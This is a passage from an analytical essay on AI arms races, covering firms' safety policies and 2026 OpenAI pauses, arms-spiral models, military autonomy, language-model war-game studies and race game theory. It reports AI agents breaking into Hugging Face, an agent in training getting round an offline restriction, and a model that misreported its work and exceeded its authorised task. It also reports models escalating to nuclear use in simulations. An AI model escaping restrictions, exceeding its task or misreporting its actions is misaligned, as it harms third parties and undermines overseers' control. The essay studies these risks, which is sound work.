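Pham and colleagues also tried races with more players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. These results only weakly test the prediction that extra rivals make a race more dangerous, because the payoffs changed with the number of players. In those races GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was last than when it was leading, consistent with the falling-behind account, but it did the opposite when its instructions described a more risk-loving executive. Language models are poor stand-ins for executives if one sentence of description can change most of their choices while the incentives stay the same.

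### Safety rules that take account of rivals

Firms' own conduct is closer to the question but harder to interpret, because nobody can rerun the past few years without the competition.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised the framework that governs its safeguards, shortly after reports, noted by The Decoder, that it had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Pressure to release quickly may explain the shorter reviews. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), suggests another explanation, which is that the firm could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to keep up. Both may be true. Automation can make a short test as good as a long one, but a firm under no pressure to release could have used the time saved for more testing.

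OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also lets the firm relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The firm must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this provision at the time.

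OpenAI has an argument for the clause that is not about market share. Once attackers can use a rival's unguarded model, a second firm's safeguards prevent less harm. But that is also when safeguards lose the second firm the most customers, so the clause would look much the same under either motive. Its conditions also have weak points. OpenAI can easily stay more protective than a careless rival, and it decides for itself whether a change is harmless. Its leadership can make that decision without the internal Safety Advisory Group. The clause shows that OpenAI expected its rivals' conduct to be relevant to its own safeguards, but not that it has lowered any.

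In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. A firm might drop such a pledge because it feared losing ground to rivals. A firm that cared only about the total danger might also drop it if it expected rivals to carry on regardless, because stopping alone would then achieve little. A third possible reason is that "adequate" is hard to define, and a firm that promises to stop at an unclear point can be accused of breaking its word. The first two explanations both depend on the race, but only the first involves putting the firm's position ahead of safety.

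### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's first pause followed actual harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning of its latest models for release, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It did not restart its largest planned run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

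OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no figures for them. It estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

A company could have done much of this without any special willingness to fall behind its rivals. An attack on another company brings legal exposure and bad publicity, and a firm whose test environment leaks has reason to fix it whatever its rivals do. New regulation is a weaker explanation, because Congress had passed no law requiring such a pause, though fear of such a law may have contributed. OpenAI also acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered all training and other runs in which models used tools. It had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. That choice could have been an honest misjudgement or the kind of skimping on safety that models of racing predict, and we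 cannot tell which from this incident alone.

OpenAI also slowed down because of a danger that had not yet caused any damage. On 7 August, it concluded that its next model, Astra, might have reached what its framework calls Critical cyber capability, such as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Although Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused internal work on the model that did not meet new security requirements and delayed parts of its development and release.

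A written policy may have made a difference here. Since 2025 the framework had committed OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI halted only part of development and continued some training under stricter controls. Whether it kept its promise depends on when those controls met the required standard. By 1 September it considered Astra safe enough to release, so this restraint delayed OpenAI by weeks.

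Another pause followed a smaller breach. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got round a restriction meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI had said in August that staff should pause a run if they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert. If this was such an alert, they took much longer than that. OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and tool use with its most powerful models until it had added precautions. The breach was minor, so the pause came before that model had caused serious harm. It also came after months of bad news, including another OpenAI model's access to an Australian health database, which The Free Press Journal's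 *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* recounts.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint before harm. The firm had planned to release the model in October but announced on 28 September that it would not. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. It was not the model involved in the breach of 20 September. The timing was awkward for OpenAI because its annual developer conference was due to take place the next day.

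Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between the new model's persistence and the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Mint reports that the model was less inclined to slack off on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this benefit against the risk. The formal models include the same choice between performance and safety. OpenAI gave up the performance, at least for now.

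OpenAI may have had commercial reasons to wait. Few customers want an agent that misreports its own work, and OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so it had less to lose by waiting. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just backed calls for a slower pace, so a release that went wrong would have been especially embarrassing. If these reasons were decisive, competition for customers helped make OpenAI careful, as the constructed example suggests it can when buyers can judge a developer's care. But buyers could have noticed these faults themselves, and they have much less reason to punish a developer for a hazard that falls mainly on outsiders.

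Written policies are a weak guide to what a firm will do under pressure, since it may show either more restraint than they require or less. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, months after it had dropped its pledge to pause, and OpenAI's clause on rivals did not prevent its pauses.

The timing of OpenAI's pauses fits two explanations. Competition may make firms careless until something goes wrong, or firms may learn quickly from incidents they could not have foreseen. A long pause by a firm that had suffered no incident and was about to lose its lead would be hard to reconcile with the first explanation. The shelved release comes closest to such a pause, but it followed a summer of incidents, and OpenAI still had a leading model on sale.

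## Arms spirals and the delegation of military decisions to machines

States that compete for military systems react, year after year, to what their rivals have already built. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist and pacifist who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, put this process into two equations. If x and y are the arms of two states, then

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

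Here k and l measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms, and a and b measure cost, which restrains a build-up more as the build-up grows. The last terms, g and h, stand for grievance, meaning the hostility or ambition that would lead a state to arm even if its rival had no weapons.

Suppose both states have a cost of 1, a grievance of 10 and the same reaction, k. Each stops adding arms when its stock equals k times the other's plus 10, so if k is below 1, both settle at 10/(1 − k). That level is 20 with a reaction of 0.5 and 100 with a reaction of 0.9. At a reaction of 1, cost only cancels the response to the rival, so grievance adds 10 to each side's arms every period, without limit. Above 1, the growth accelerates. When the two states differ, their arms settle only if the product of their reactions, kl, is smaller than the product of their costs, ab. With costs of 1, a state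 with a reaction of 1.5 can therefore reach a balance with a rival whose reaction is 0.5.

A small increase in grievance adds more arms as the reaction approaches 1. At 0.9, if one state's grievance rises from 10 to 11, both states end up with about 5 more units of arms. Goodwill, which counts as a negative grievance, can lead states to disarm. With a reaction of 1.5 and a grievance of −10 on each side, two equally armed states disarm completely if they start below 20 units and arm without limit if they start above 20.

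Richardson thought his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. He compared them with the defence spending of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary from 1909 to 1913. When he plotted the yearly increase in their combined spending against the total, the points lay close to a straight line, as the equations predict. But five years of budgets give only four increases, and many other models would fit them. States also take time to react. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds a delay to an expanded version of the equations and shows that a long enough delay can turn a stable balance into recurring cycles of build-up and détente.

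Believers in deterrence dispute the sign of the reaction. They think weakness invites attack, and a rival that sees it cannot win will give up. Suppose one state still has a reaction of 0.5 but its rival's is −0.5, so the rival arms less as the first state arms more. The first state then settles at 12 and its rival at 4, whereas each settles at 20 in the spiral. Believers in the spiral usually cite 1914, and believers in deterrence cite the 1930s, when concessions failed to satisfy Hitler.

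Each account can be right about some rivals, and a policy that suits one kind of rival can be disastrous with the other. Firmness frightens a state that wants only safety, and concessions encourage one that wants conquest. A rival's build-up doesn't show which kind it is, since frightened states and greedy ones both buy weapons. Its choice of weapons can be more informative, if outsiders can tell which are for defence.

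### Attack, defence and telling them apart

Jervis argued that the security dilemma depends on two variables. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage, which he measured partly by how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. The other is whether weapons and postures that protect a state look different from those that threaten its neighbours.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
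|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders cannot tell them apart** | Most dangerous. States arm in ways that threaten others, and striking first may pay. | The dilemma remains, but states can often make themselves safe without endangering others much. |
| **Outsiders can tell them apart** | Aggressors have an opening, but their weapons give warning. | Safest. States that want only security can buy defences and show that they have. |

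States may be able to see a rival's weapon but not tell whether it is meant for attack or defence. Even anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive, can support an attack. Jervis pointed out that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences to cover its advancing troops.

Software is even harder for rivals to assess than hardware. Satellite images can reveal a missile silo, but they can't show what a model in a data centre is for, and a copy of that model can be put to another use within hours. The ability to find software flaws, which led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's release, helps defenders patch their own systems and attackers break into other people's.

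An intruder who hacks into a rival's power grid to spy could use the same access to sabotage it, so the victim has reason to assume that sabotage is planned. The intruder may also lose access with the next security update, and so has an incentive to use it early in a crisis. It is less clear whether attackers have the overall advantage. They need only one open flaw, but switching off a grid for a day does not capture anything. AI could also favour defenders if it speeds up repairs more than intrusions.

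Drones can help both attackers and defenders. In Ukraine, small, cheap drones have made it very dangerous to gather vehicles near the front, which mostly helps the defender. In June 2025, however, Ukraine smuggled more than a hundred drones into Russia by lorry and struck bombers at air bases far from the front. Similar drones can stop an invasion or carry out such a raid, so other states cannot easily tell a defensive drone force from an offensive one. Attack and defence are therefore harder to tell apart with all three technologies than they were with fortresses. But the three don't all necessarily belong in the most dangerous cell of the table, because defence may still have the advantage, as it seems to with small drones on the battlefield.

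### Whether arms races lead to war

The naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914 involved both an arms spiral and a failed attempt at deterrence. Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran Germany's navy office, won funding for a battle fleet in 1898 and for a much larger one in 1900. He reasoned that Britain would not risk war with a fleet that could cripple the Royal Navy even in defeat, and so would treat Germany with more respect. Britain built more ships instead. In 1906 it launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete, including Britain's own. This reduced the value of Britain's lead and gave Germany a chance to catch up by building ships of the new type.

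Germany began laying down four large modern warships a year in 1908. British ministers feared that it was secretly building even faster, and a major political controversy followed in 1909. The Admiralty wanted six new battleships and its critics in the cabinet offered four, but Britain eventually ordered eight. A diplomatic mission to Berlin in 1912 failed, partly because Germany wanted a promise of British neutrality in a European war, which Britain refused to give.

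Cost then began to slow the race, as the cost term in Richardson's equations would suggest. Germany also had to pay for a larger army, which from 1912 took priority for funding. Britain kept a clear lead at sea, and the naval race had eased by the time a crisis in the Balkans led to war in 1914. The race had pushed Britain towards France and so helped decide who fought whom, but it is much harder to show that it caused the war.

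In *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), the political scientist Michael Wallace tested whether arms races lead to war by examining 99 serious disputes between pairs of major powers from 1816 to 1965. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes that took place during an arms race (82 per cent), but only 3 of the other 71 (4 per cent). If those rates are accurate, an arms race is one of the best predictors of war yet found.

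Critics soon objected to Wallace's method. Many of his wars were separate pairs of countries within the two world wars, so a few decisions in 1914 and 1939 counted many times over. He also multiplied the two sides' rates of military growth, so a steep build-up by one side alone could count as a race. In 1983 Paul Diehl combined the pairs that belonged to the same war and counted an arms race only when both sides raised military spending quickly. He found that only 3 of 12 disputes with a mutual build-up ended in war, and that 10 of the 13 wars in his data did not follow one.

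In Diehl's data, the rate of war was 25 per cent with a mutual build-up and about 14 per cent without one. With only 12 races, chance could easily have produced that gap or hidden a larger one, so the data don't show that arms races are harmless. Susan Sample revisited the question in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), using disputes between major powers up to 1993. She found that mutual build-ups were associated with escalation to war, although her work also indicates that the link weakened or vanished after 1945, when nuclear weapons made such wars far more destructive.

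All these studies started from disputes, so they would miss an arms race that deterred one. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison avoided this problem in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005) by starting from pairs of rival states, whether or not they were in a dispute. They found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely. In *Just Part of the Game?* (2011), Rider, Findley and Diehl found that arms races were linked to war mainly in rivalries that had already lasted a long time.

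It is hard to tell whether arms races cause wars, because states arm when they expect to fight. A bitter territorial dispute can produce both the build-up and the war, and researchers can't assign arms races to countries at random. An arms race is probably a warning sign and may well add to the danger, but ending it would leave the dispute in place. This research is also hard to apply to AI because it uses military spending to measure arms races, and a model that a private firm trains for civilian customers doesn't appear in a defence budget.

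### Faster weapons and less time to judge

Arms races can also change how states make decisions in a crisis. Suppose an enemy missile takes ten minutes to arrive, detecting it takes three, and launching a reply takes two. Commanders have five minutes to work out whether the warning is real. If the enemy then fields a missile that arrives in six minutes, they have only one minute. They can accept the risk of losing their forces, pay to make those forces better able to survive an attack, or let software order the reply. If they choose software, the enemy faces the same problem, because its human commanders are now slower.

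Delegation of this kind can happen gradually. Software may begin by sorting sensor data, then recommend targets, and eventually fire unless an operator objects. An operator who has seconds to respond and no other source of information will usually accept what the screen shows. In 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, after its software classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. The soldiers in charge had about a minute to decide. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) warn in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* that people who depend on AI advisers may carry out the advisers' proposals with so little thought that the software effectively makes the decisions.

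The next danger arises when two automated systems react to each other. In a harmless example from 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used algorithms to price a textbook about flies, one at 0.9983 times its competitor's price and the other at about 1.27 times. Each rule was sensible enough on its own, but together they raised both prices by about 27 per cent with each round of adjustments, and one copy reached $23.7 million before a seller noticed. In Richardson's terms, the product of the two reactions was above 1.

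Two armed forces could escalate a conflict in the same way if each had an automated system that answered any hostile move with a slightly stronger one. A jammed radar might set off a cyberattack, and the cyberattack a missile strike, before anyone had established why the radar was jammed. Each side can test its own system thoroughly, but neither can test the combination, because rivals do not share their military software. A missile strike also cannot be reversed afterwards, unlike a price that booksellers' software has driven too high.

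A person can break this chain by doubting the data. In September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. An automatic rule that treated every such warning as real would have reported an attack to his superiors. People also misjudge, and tired or frightened officers have made crises worse. To judge a warning well, a commander mainly needs time to ask questions.

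Speed is decisive only when a slow response would mean defeat. A government whose missile submarines would survive a first strike can wait for better information, whatever its rival automates. Automated defence can even give commanders more time to decide, because a captain whose ship automatically shoots down incoming missiles has less reason to fire hastily at others. The danger is greatest when automation extends to retaliation and when forces are vulnerable enough to make a preventive attack somewhat appealing.

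### Autonomy in use, and the case for it

According to the Turkish broadcaster A News, a lethal autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without human intervention. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Some of these weapons do not use AI, and many military drones are not autonomous, because a remote pilot makes the decisions.

The war in Ukraine offers some of the clearest evidence of partial autonomy. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported in March 2025 that Ukrainian forces were using software to fly attack drones over the last stretch to a target, where jamming often cuts the pilot's radio link. A person still chose the target. Bondar put the success rate at 70 to 80 per cent with the software and 10 to 20 per cent without it. The use of this software is a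 direct result of competition, since each improvement in Russian jamming made drones that depended on a pilot less useful.

It is hard to establish how much further militaries had gone in delegating decisions to machines by late 2026. A News reports that autonomous functions are spreading, but that public information often does not show how far people were involved in a particular attack. International talks in November gave no indication either, as they ended with only an agreement to keep working on possible rules.

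Autonomous weapons could have humanitarian advantages. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a machine could be more restrained than a soldier because it feels no anger or fear and does not need to fire in self-defense. It can wait until it has identified its target because its owner can accept losing it. More accurate guidance can also reduce the number of shots, and a weapon that calls off an attack when a civilian appears would be better than an artillery shell, which cannot be recalled.

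Whether militaries build such weapons depends on the requirements they set. The drone software that Bondar described improves the chance of hitting the chosen target, but accuracy does not show whether the target was chosen correctly. It can also make commanders willing to attack where they would previously have held back. Drones' errors are also less independent than soldiers' errors. If thousands of drones run the same faulty recognition program, they can all make the same mistake, much as banks that hold the same bad mortgages are exposed to the same losses. A government that wants restraint could accept slower weapons with more checks, but one that fears a faster enemy has a strong reason not to.

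### Language models in simulated crises

In an early study, Rivera and colleagues simulated how AI systems might behave if governments let them make strategic decisions. In each simulation, eight copies of one language model each ran an invented country for 14 simulated days, with one turn per day. They could choose among 27 kinds of action, ranging from trade talks to nuclear strikes. The researchers used five models and three starting points: an invasion, a cyberattack and a neutral situation with no conflict.

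All five models escalated to some degree, sometimes suddenly and even from the neutral start. They tended to build up arms against each other, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Some models' outputs cited deterrence or the advantage of striking first as reasons for their choices. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now long out of date, and one of them had not been trained to be less harmful. The study is useful today mainly because it showed that an arms spiral can appear between systems not designed to race.

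*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one. Payne ran 21 games with 329 turns in total.

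At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the 95 per cent figure to threats, and the paper gives the same percentage for games in which both sides made nuclear signals. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases an accident pushed GPT-5.2 from a lower level of nuclear action to all-out war. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making a concession. After a nuclear-level move, the opponent backed down only a quarter of the time.

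The rules explain part of this. The side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to how much more aggressive it was, and a large enough lead won the game. A player that made a concession would therefore normally lose territory, so the models were partly doing what the game rewarded. However, the rules did not force them to do so. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in one scenario, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling for 40 turns, although one was slowly losing territory.

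GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, with little escalation, and won six of its eight games with a deadline, usually after escalating sharply. A deadline meant that a losing side would soon have no chance to recover, but it did not reduce the model's time to think about each move, so this result does not support the argument about speed. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

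Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to treating war games between language models as evidence about human crises. They argue that war games are useful because they show how people reason under pressure, whereas a game between language models shows only how the models behave. They also find the escalation in these games unsurprising. Much of the published writing on nuclear strategy concerns threats and resolve, and governments publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on being believed. Models learn from those texts and not from the private conversations in which officials express more doubt. This explanation is plausible but untested, and it would not make the behaviour any safer in a system that advises a government.

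Models that advise on military decisions are a more realistic concern than models that control nuclear weapons. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but that militaries already use models to support decisions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in a role closer to this one, asking them to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. It collected about 380,000 answers.

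In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model recommended nuclear use in more than 1.9 per cent of its answers. Payne's figure of 95 per cent is much higher partly because it counts whole games, which averaged about 16 turns with two decisions in each. If every decision carried an independent 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 45 per cent of games that long would include it. A low rate per answer can therefore still add up to a substantial risk over a long crisis. The rest of the gap may come from Payne's scoring, the interaction between the players or differences between the models, since only GPT-5.2 took part in both studies.

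The models' advice on the benchmark was also unstable. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, changing only the order of the options. All five answers agreed for just 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, and three chose them more often when extra sentences raised the stakes and mentioned a nuclear strike. An official who consulted such a model once could not know whether it would give the same answer again. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but that commitment does not cover the advice those people rely on.

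Instructions may affect escalation as much as the choice of model does. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game in which AI players running two nuclear-armed countries found ways out of a border dispute until one side was told to win it. League and Dawson acknowledge that they ran too few games to establish the cause. If the pattern holds, tests with neutral instructions will understate the danger, because a military that expects to fight a rival will usually tell its systems to win.

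## Expected shifts in power, preventive attack and the search for a decisive lead

A government that controls its weapons and reads its rival correctly may still have a reason to start a war if it expects to be weaker later. War wastes lives and money, so there is usually some division of the stakes that both sides would prefer to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) identifies the commitment problem as one reason rational states sometimes fail to agree on such a division. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traces several apparently different causes of war to the same problem, which large and rapid shifts in power create.

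Suppose states A and B divide 50 points between them in each of two periods, and B is growing stronger. If they fight in the first period, the winner takes all 100 points and A wins with probability 0.8. If they fight in the second period, only that period's 50 points are at stake and A wins with probability 0.2. Each side loses 10 points from fighting in either period.

Attacking now gives A 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 and leaves B with 10. Both would do better if A took all 50 points in the first period and 25 in the second. B would promise A those 25 points, but nobody can make it keep the promise. By the second period, A can expect 0.2 × 50 − 10 = 0 from a war, so it would have to accept whatever B offered, and B could keep everything. Peace therefore gives A at most the first 50 points, less than the 70 from attacking, so A attacks.

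This assumes that B sets the terms in the second period. If A set them, it could demand up to 20 points, and peace would be worth the same to A as attacking. When B sets the terms, peace is possible if A's later chance of winning is at least 0.6, because A can then expect 0.6 × 50 − 10 = 20 from a later war and B must offer it that much. Peace is also possible if war costs each side at least 30. A may attack even if it is unsure that the shift is coming. If it would otherwise keep its 0.8 chance of winning, it attacks whenever it thinks the shift is more than one-third likely.

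A smaller shift in power is enough to provoke an attack when the winner's gains last longer. With four periods instead of two, A attacks if its chance of winning will fall below about 0.73 in the next period.

### Lasting dominance as a motive for attack

Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks, would be an extreme case of a shift in power if it brought lasting dominance. The shift could be large and sudden, and the loser might never recover. A state that expected to lose might consider a preventive attack, made now because it expects to be weaker later. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller lists possible targets, including data centres, chip factories, power supplies, the models themselves and the people who build them. The means include missiles,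 cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination. A state that already had the technology might also attack to stop others from catching up.

States have often passed up such chances. From 1945 to 1949, the United States alone had nuclear weapons, and it did not attack the Soviet Union. It considered striking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964 but decided against it. Israel did bomb Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but Iraq then pursued a bomb in secret, with far more money and staff. In the example, A's victory settles both periods, whereas a raid that only delays a rival leaves most of the shift still to come and may make the rival more determined.

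*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives further reasons to doubt that states would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. The two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

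Nuclear retaliation would raise A's losses from open war far above the 30 points at which it holds back. An attacker might lose very little from untraceable sabotage, so this is the more likely form of preventive attack between nuclear powers.

### The case for winning the race

If a decisive shift in power is coming, a state may prefer to be the one that gains from it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case for the United States in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that a comfortable lead would let the country slow down at the dangerous moment and do extra safety work without losing, and would keep the technology from an authoritarian rival that might use it to make its rule permanent. He argued that the United States could then lead an international safety regime from a position of strength.

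The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives some support to the claim about safety. In it, the leader of a race would accept a 90 per cent risk of disaster with a lead of 0.1, but only a 20 per cent risk with a lead of 0.8. A state that is two years ahead, unlike one that is two months ahead, can spend a year on safety and keep its lead.

In that model, however, the lead arises by chance. A real state has to gain its lead by moving faster, and its rival can respond. The leader must also choose to use its lead to improve safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States would, since the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its makers intend. They also think it far from clear that China is racing to superintelligence, and the United States has itself loosened its export controls on advanced chips. If China isn't racing, an American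 sprint could cause it to start.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the two main assumptions behind the case for racing to build superintelligence make racing self-defeating. The assumptions, which they grant, are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

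A decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in power, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. It also requires a way to overcome nuclear deterrence. But a state that saw its deterrent was about to fail would have good reason to attack before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the leader to avoid such an attack. Its rivals might not understand what was happening, but the argument for racing depends on their understanding it. The leader might keep the project secret, but the project would probably be too large to hide. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win, in which case the race would be close and the leader could lose.

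The argument for racing also assumes that the winner would control what it had built. Katzke and Futerman point out that a system able to overpower a great power's armed forces would also endanger its owner if it escaped control, though they take no position on how likely that is. The military argument depends on a sudden leap, which leaves the least time to learn how to control the system, and a race shortens that time further.

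Even a superintelligence under human control might not protect democracy. The officials or executives in charge of it would gain as much power over their own citizens as over foreign armies, and a hurried, secret project would leave the public little say.

If each of these three dangers independently had a 20 per cent chance of ruining the victory, the winner would escape all three only 51 per cent of the time. Assuming a ruined victory is worth nothing, racing alone would then beat joint restraint only if an unspoiled victory were worth about twice as much as restraint. On assumptions like these, Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two powers face a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, so a way of checking compliance could keep both out of the race.

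That conclusion depends on whose preferences count. Citizens have good reason to fear the third danger, a concentration of power at home, but the leaders who would hold that power may welcome it. For those leaders, the game may still be a prisoner's dilemma. The critique also does not apply to those who want only a general technological advantage, which Katzke and Futerman accept a country can pursue without racing to superintelligence.

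### Going first when everyone shares the disaster

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker result. Pre-emption here means deploying a technology before a rival does, rather than attacking the rival. The first state to deploy pays an investment cost I. With probability π the technology works and is worth V, of which the second state gets a share S. Otherwise a disaster costs each state D. The payoffs are

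First: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected cost of disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so however large it is, it cancels out when a state compares going first with going second.

With π = 0.5, I = 10, D = 200 and S = 0 (the winner takes everything), going first is better than going second whenever V exceeds 20, but its expected value is positive only when V exceeds 220. If V is 100, the first state expects −60 and the second −100, so each would rather go first even though both expect to lose. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". Doubling D to 400 raises the upper threshold to 420 and leaves the lower one at 20, so a worse disaster widens the range in which states deploy at an expected loss.

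A state that thinks itself more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. Suppose it puts its own chance of success at 50 per cent and its rival's at 40. With D at 200, it expects −120 if the rival deploys and −110 if it deploys a worthless technology itself, so it would still go first. This calculation formalises the argument for keeping power from a worse rival, and both sides can believe that argument at once.

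The calculation leaves out the possibility that neither state deploys, which would give both of them 0. Tan excludes it on purpose by assuming that the race is already under way and that the rival will keep going. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models an earlier choice. Two states decide whether to race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or to pause and make the technology safe.

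A simplified version with two equal states shows the difference. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 0. A state that races alone always wins, and if both race or neither does, each has an even chance. The risk of catastrophe is 15 per cent if either state races, and a catastrophe does harm C to each state.

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Race alone | Both pause | Both race | Pause alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
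| 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.275 | −0.15 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.175 | −0.60 | Stag hunt |

If the rival races, racing is better by 0.425 in both rows because the cost of catastrophe cancels out, as it does in Tan's model. If the rival pauses, the cost counts in full, and pausing is better once C exceeds about 2.3. The prospect of a shared disaster can therefore deter a state from starting a race but may not make it leave one that its rival is certain to continue.

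In the full model, which also covers unequal states, Roussel and colleagues find that racing is the only stable outcome when the states are close and both rate the harm from losing control as low. If they rate it somewhat higher and one state is well ahead, the leader may pause while the laggard races to overtake it. If they rate it high enough, both pause. The result depends on how governments perceive that harm. Roussel and colleagues think perceptions are changing, and cite a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed building superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Governments may see it differently, and Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

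Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. One is a deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. To align private choices with the good of both players, the deposit would have to be 2D, twice each player's loss from a global catastrophe, and Tan accepts that nobody could pay that much. A smaller deposit would still help. The other way is to share the prize. With D at 200 in the example above, the second state would need about 48 per cent of it. But a state with lasting dominance would have no more reason to hand over 48 per cent than B had to hand over 25 points. Prize-sharing therefore faces the commitment problem unless the winner's power has limits.

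The model also implies that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race, because it would change only the states' estimate of D. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 fit this prediction poorly, although they lasted only weeks and a firm's reasons for stopping differ from a state's.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A state that could reliably stop its rival's project later would not need to attack now. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, builds on this idea with a strategy called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. In it, if one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, and because every state expects this, none tries. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but the threat is milder. It deters mainly by ensuring that the attempt would fail, whereas nuclear deterrence works by making an attack ruinous for the attacker.

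Hendrycks and his co-authors argued that the great powers were already in this position, because large AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. Others doubt this, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025).

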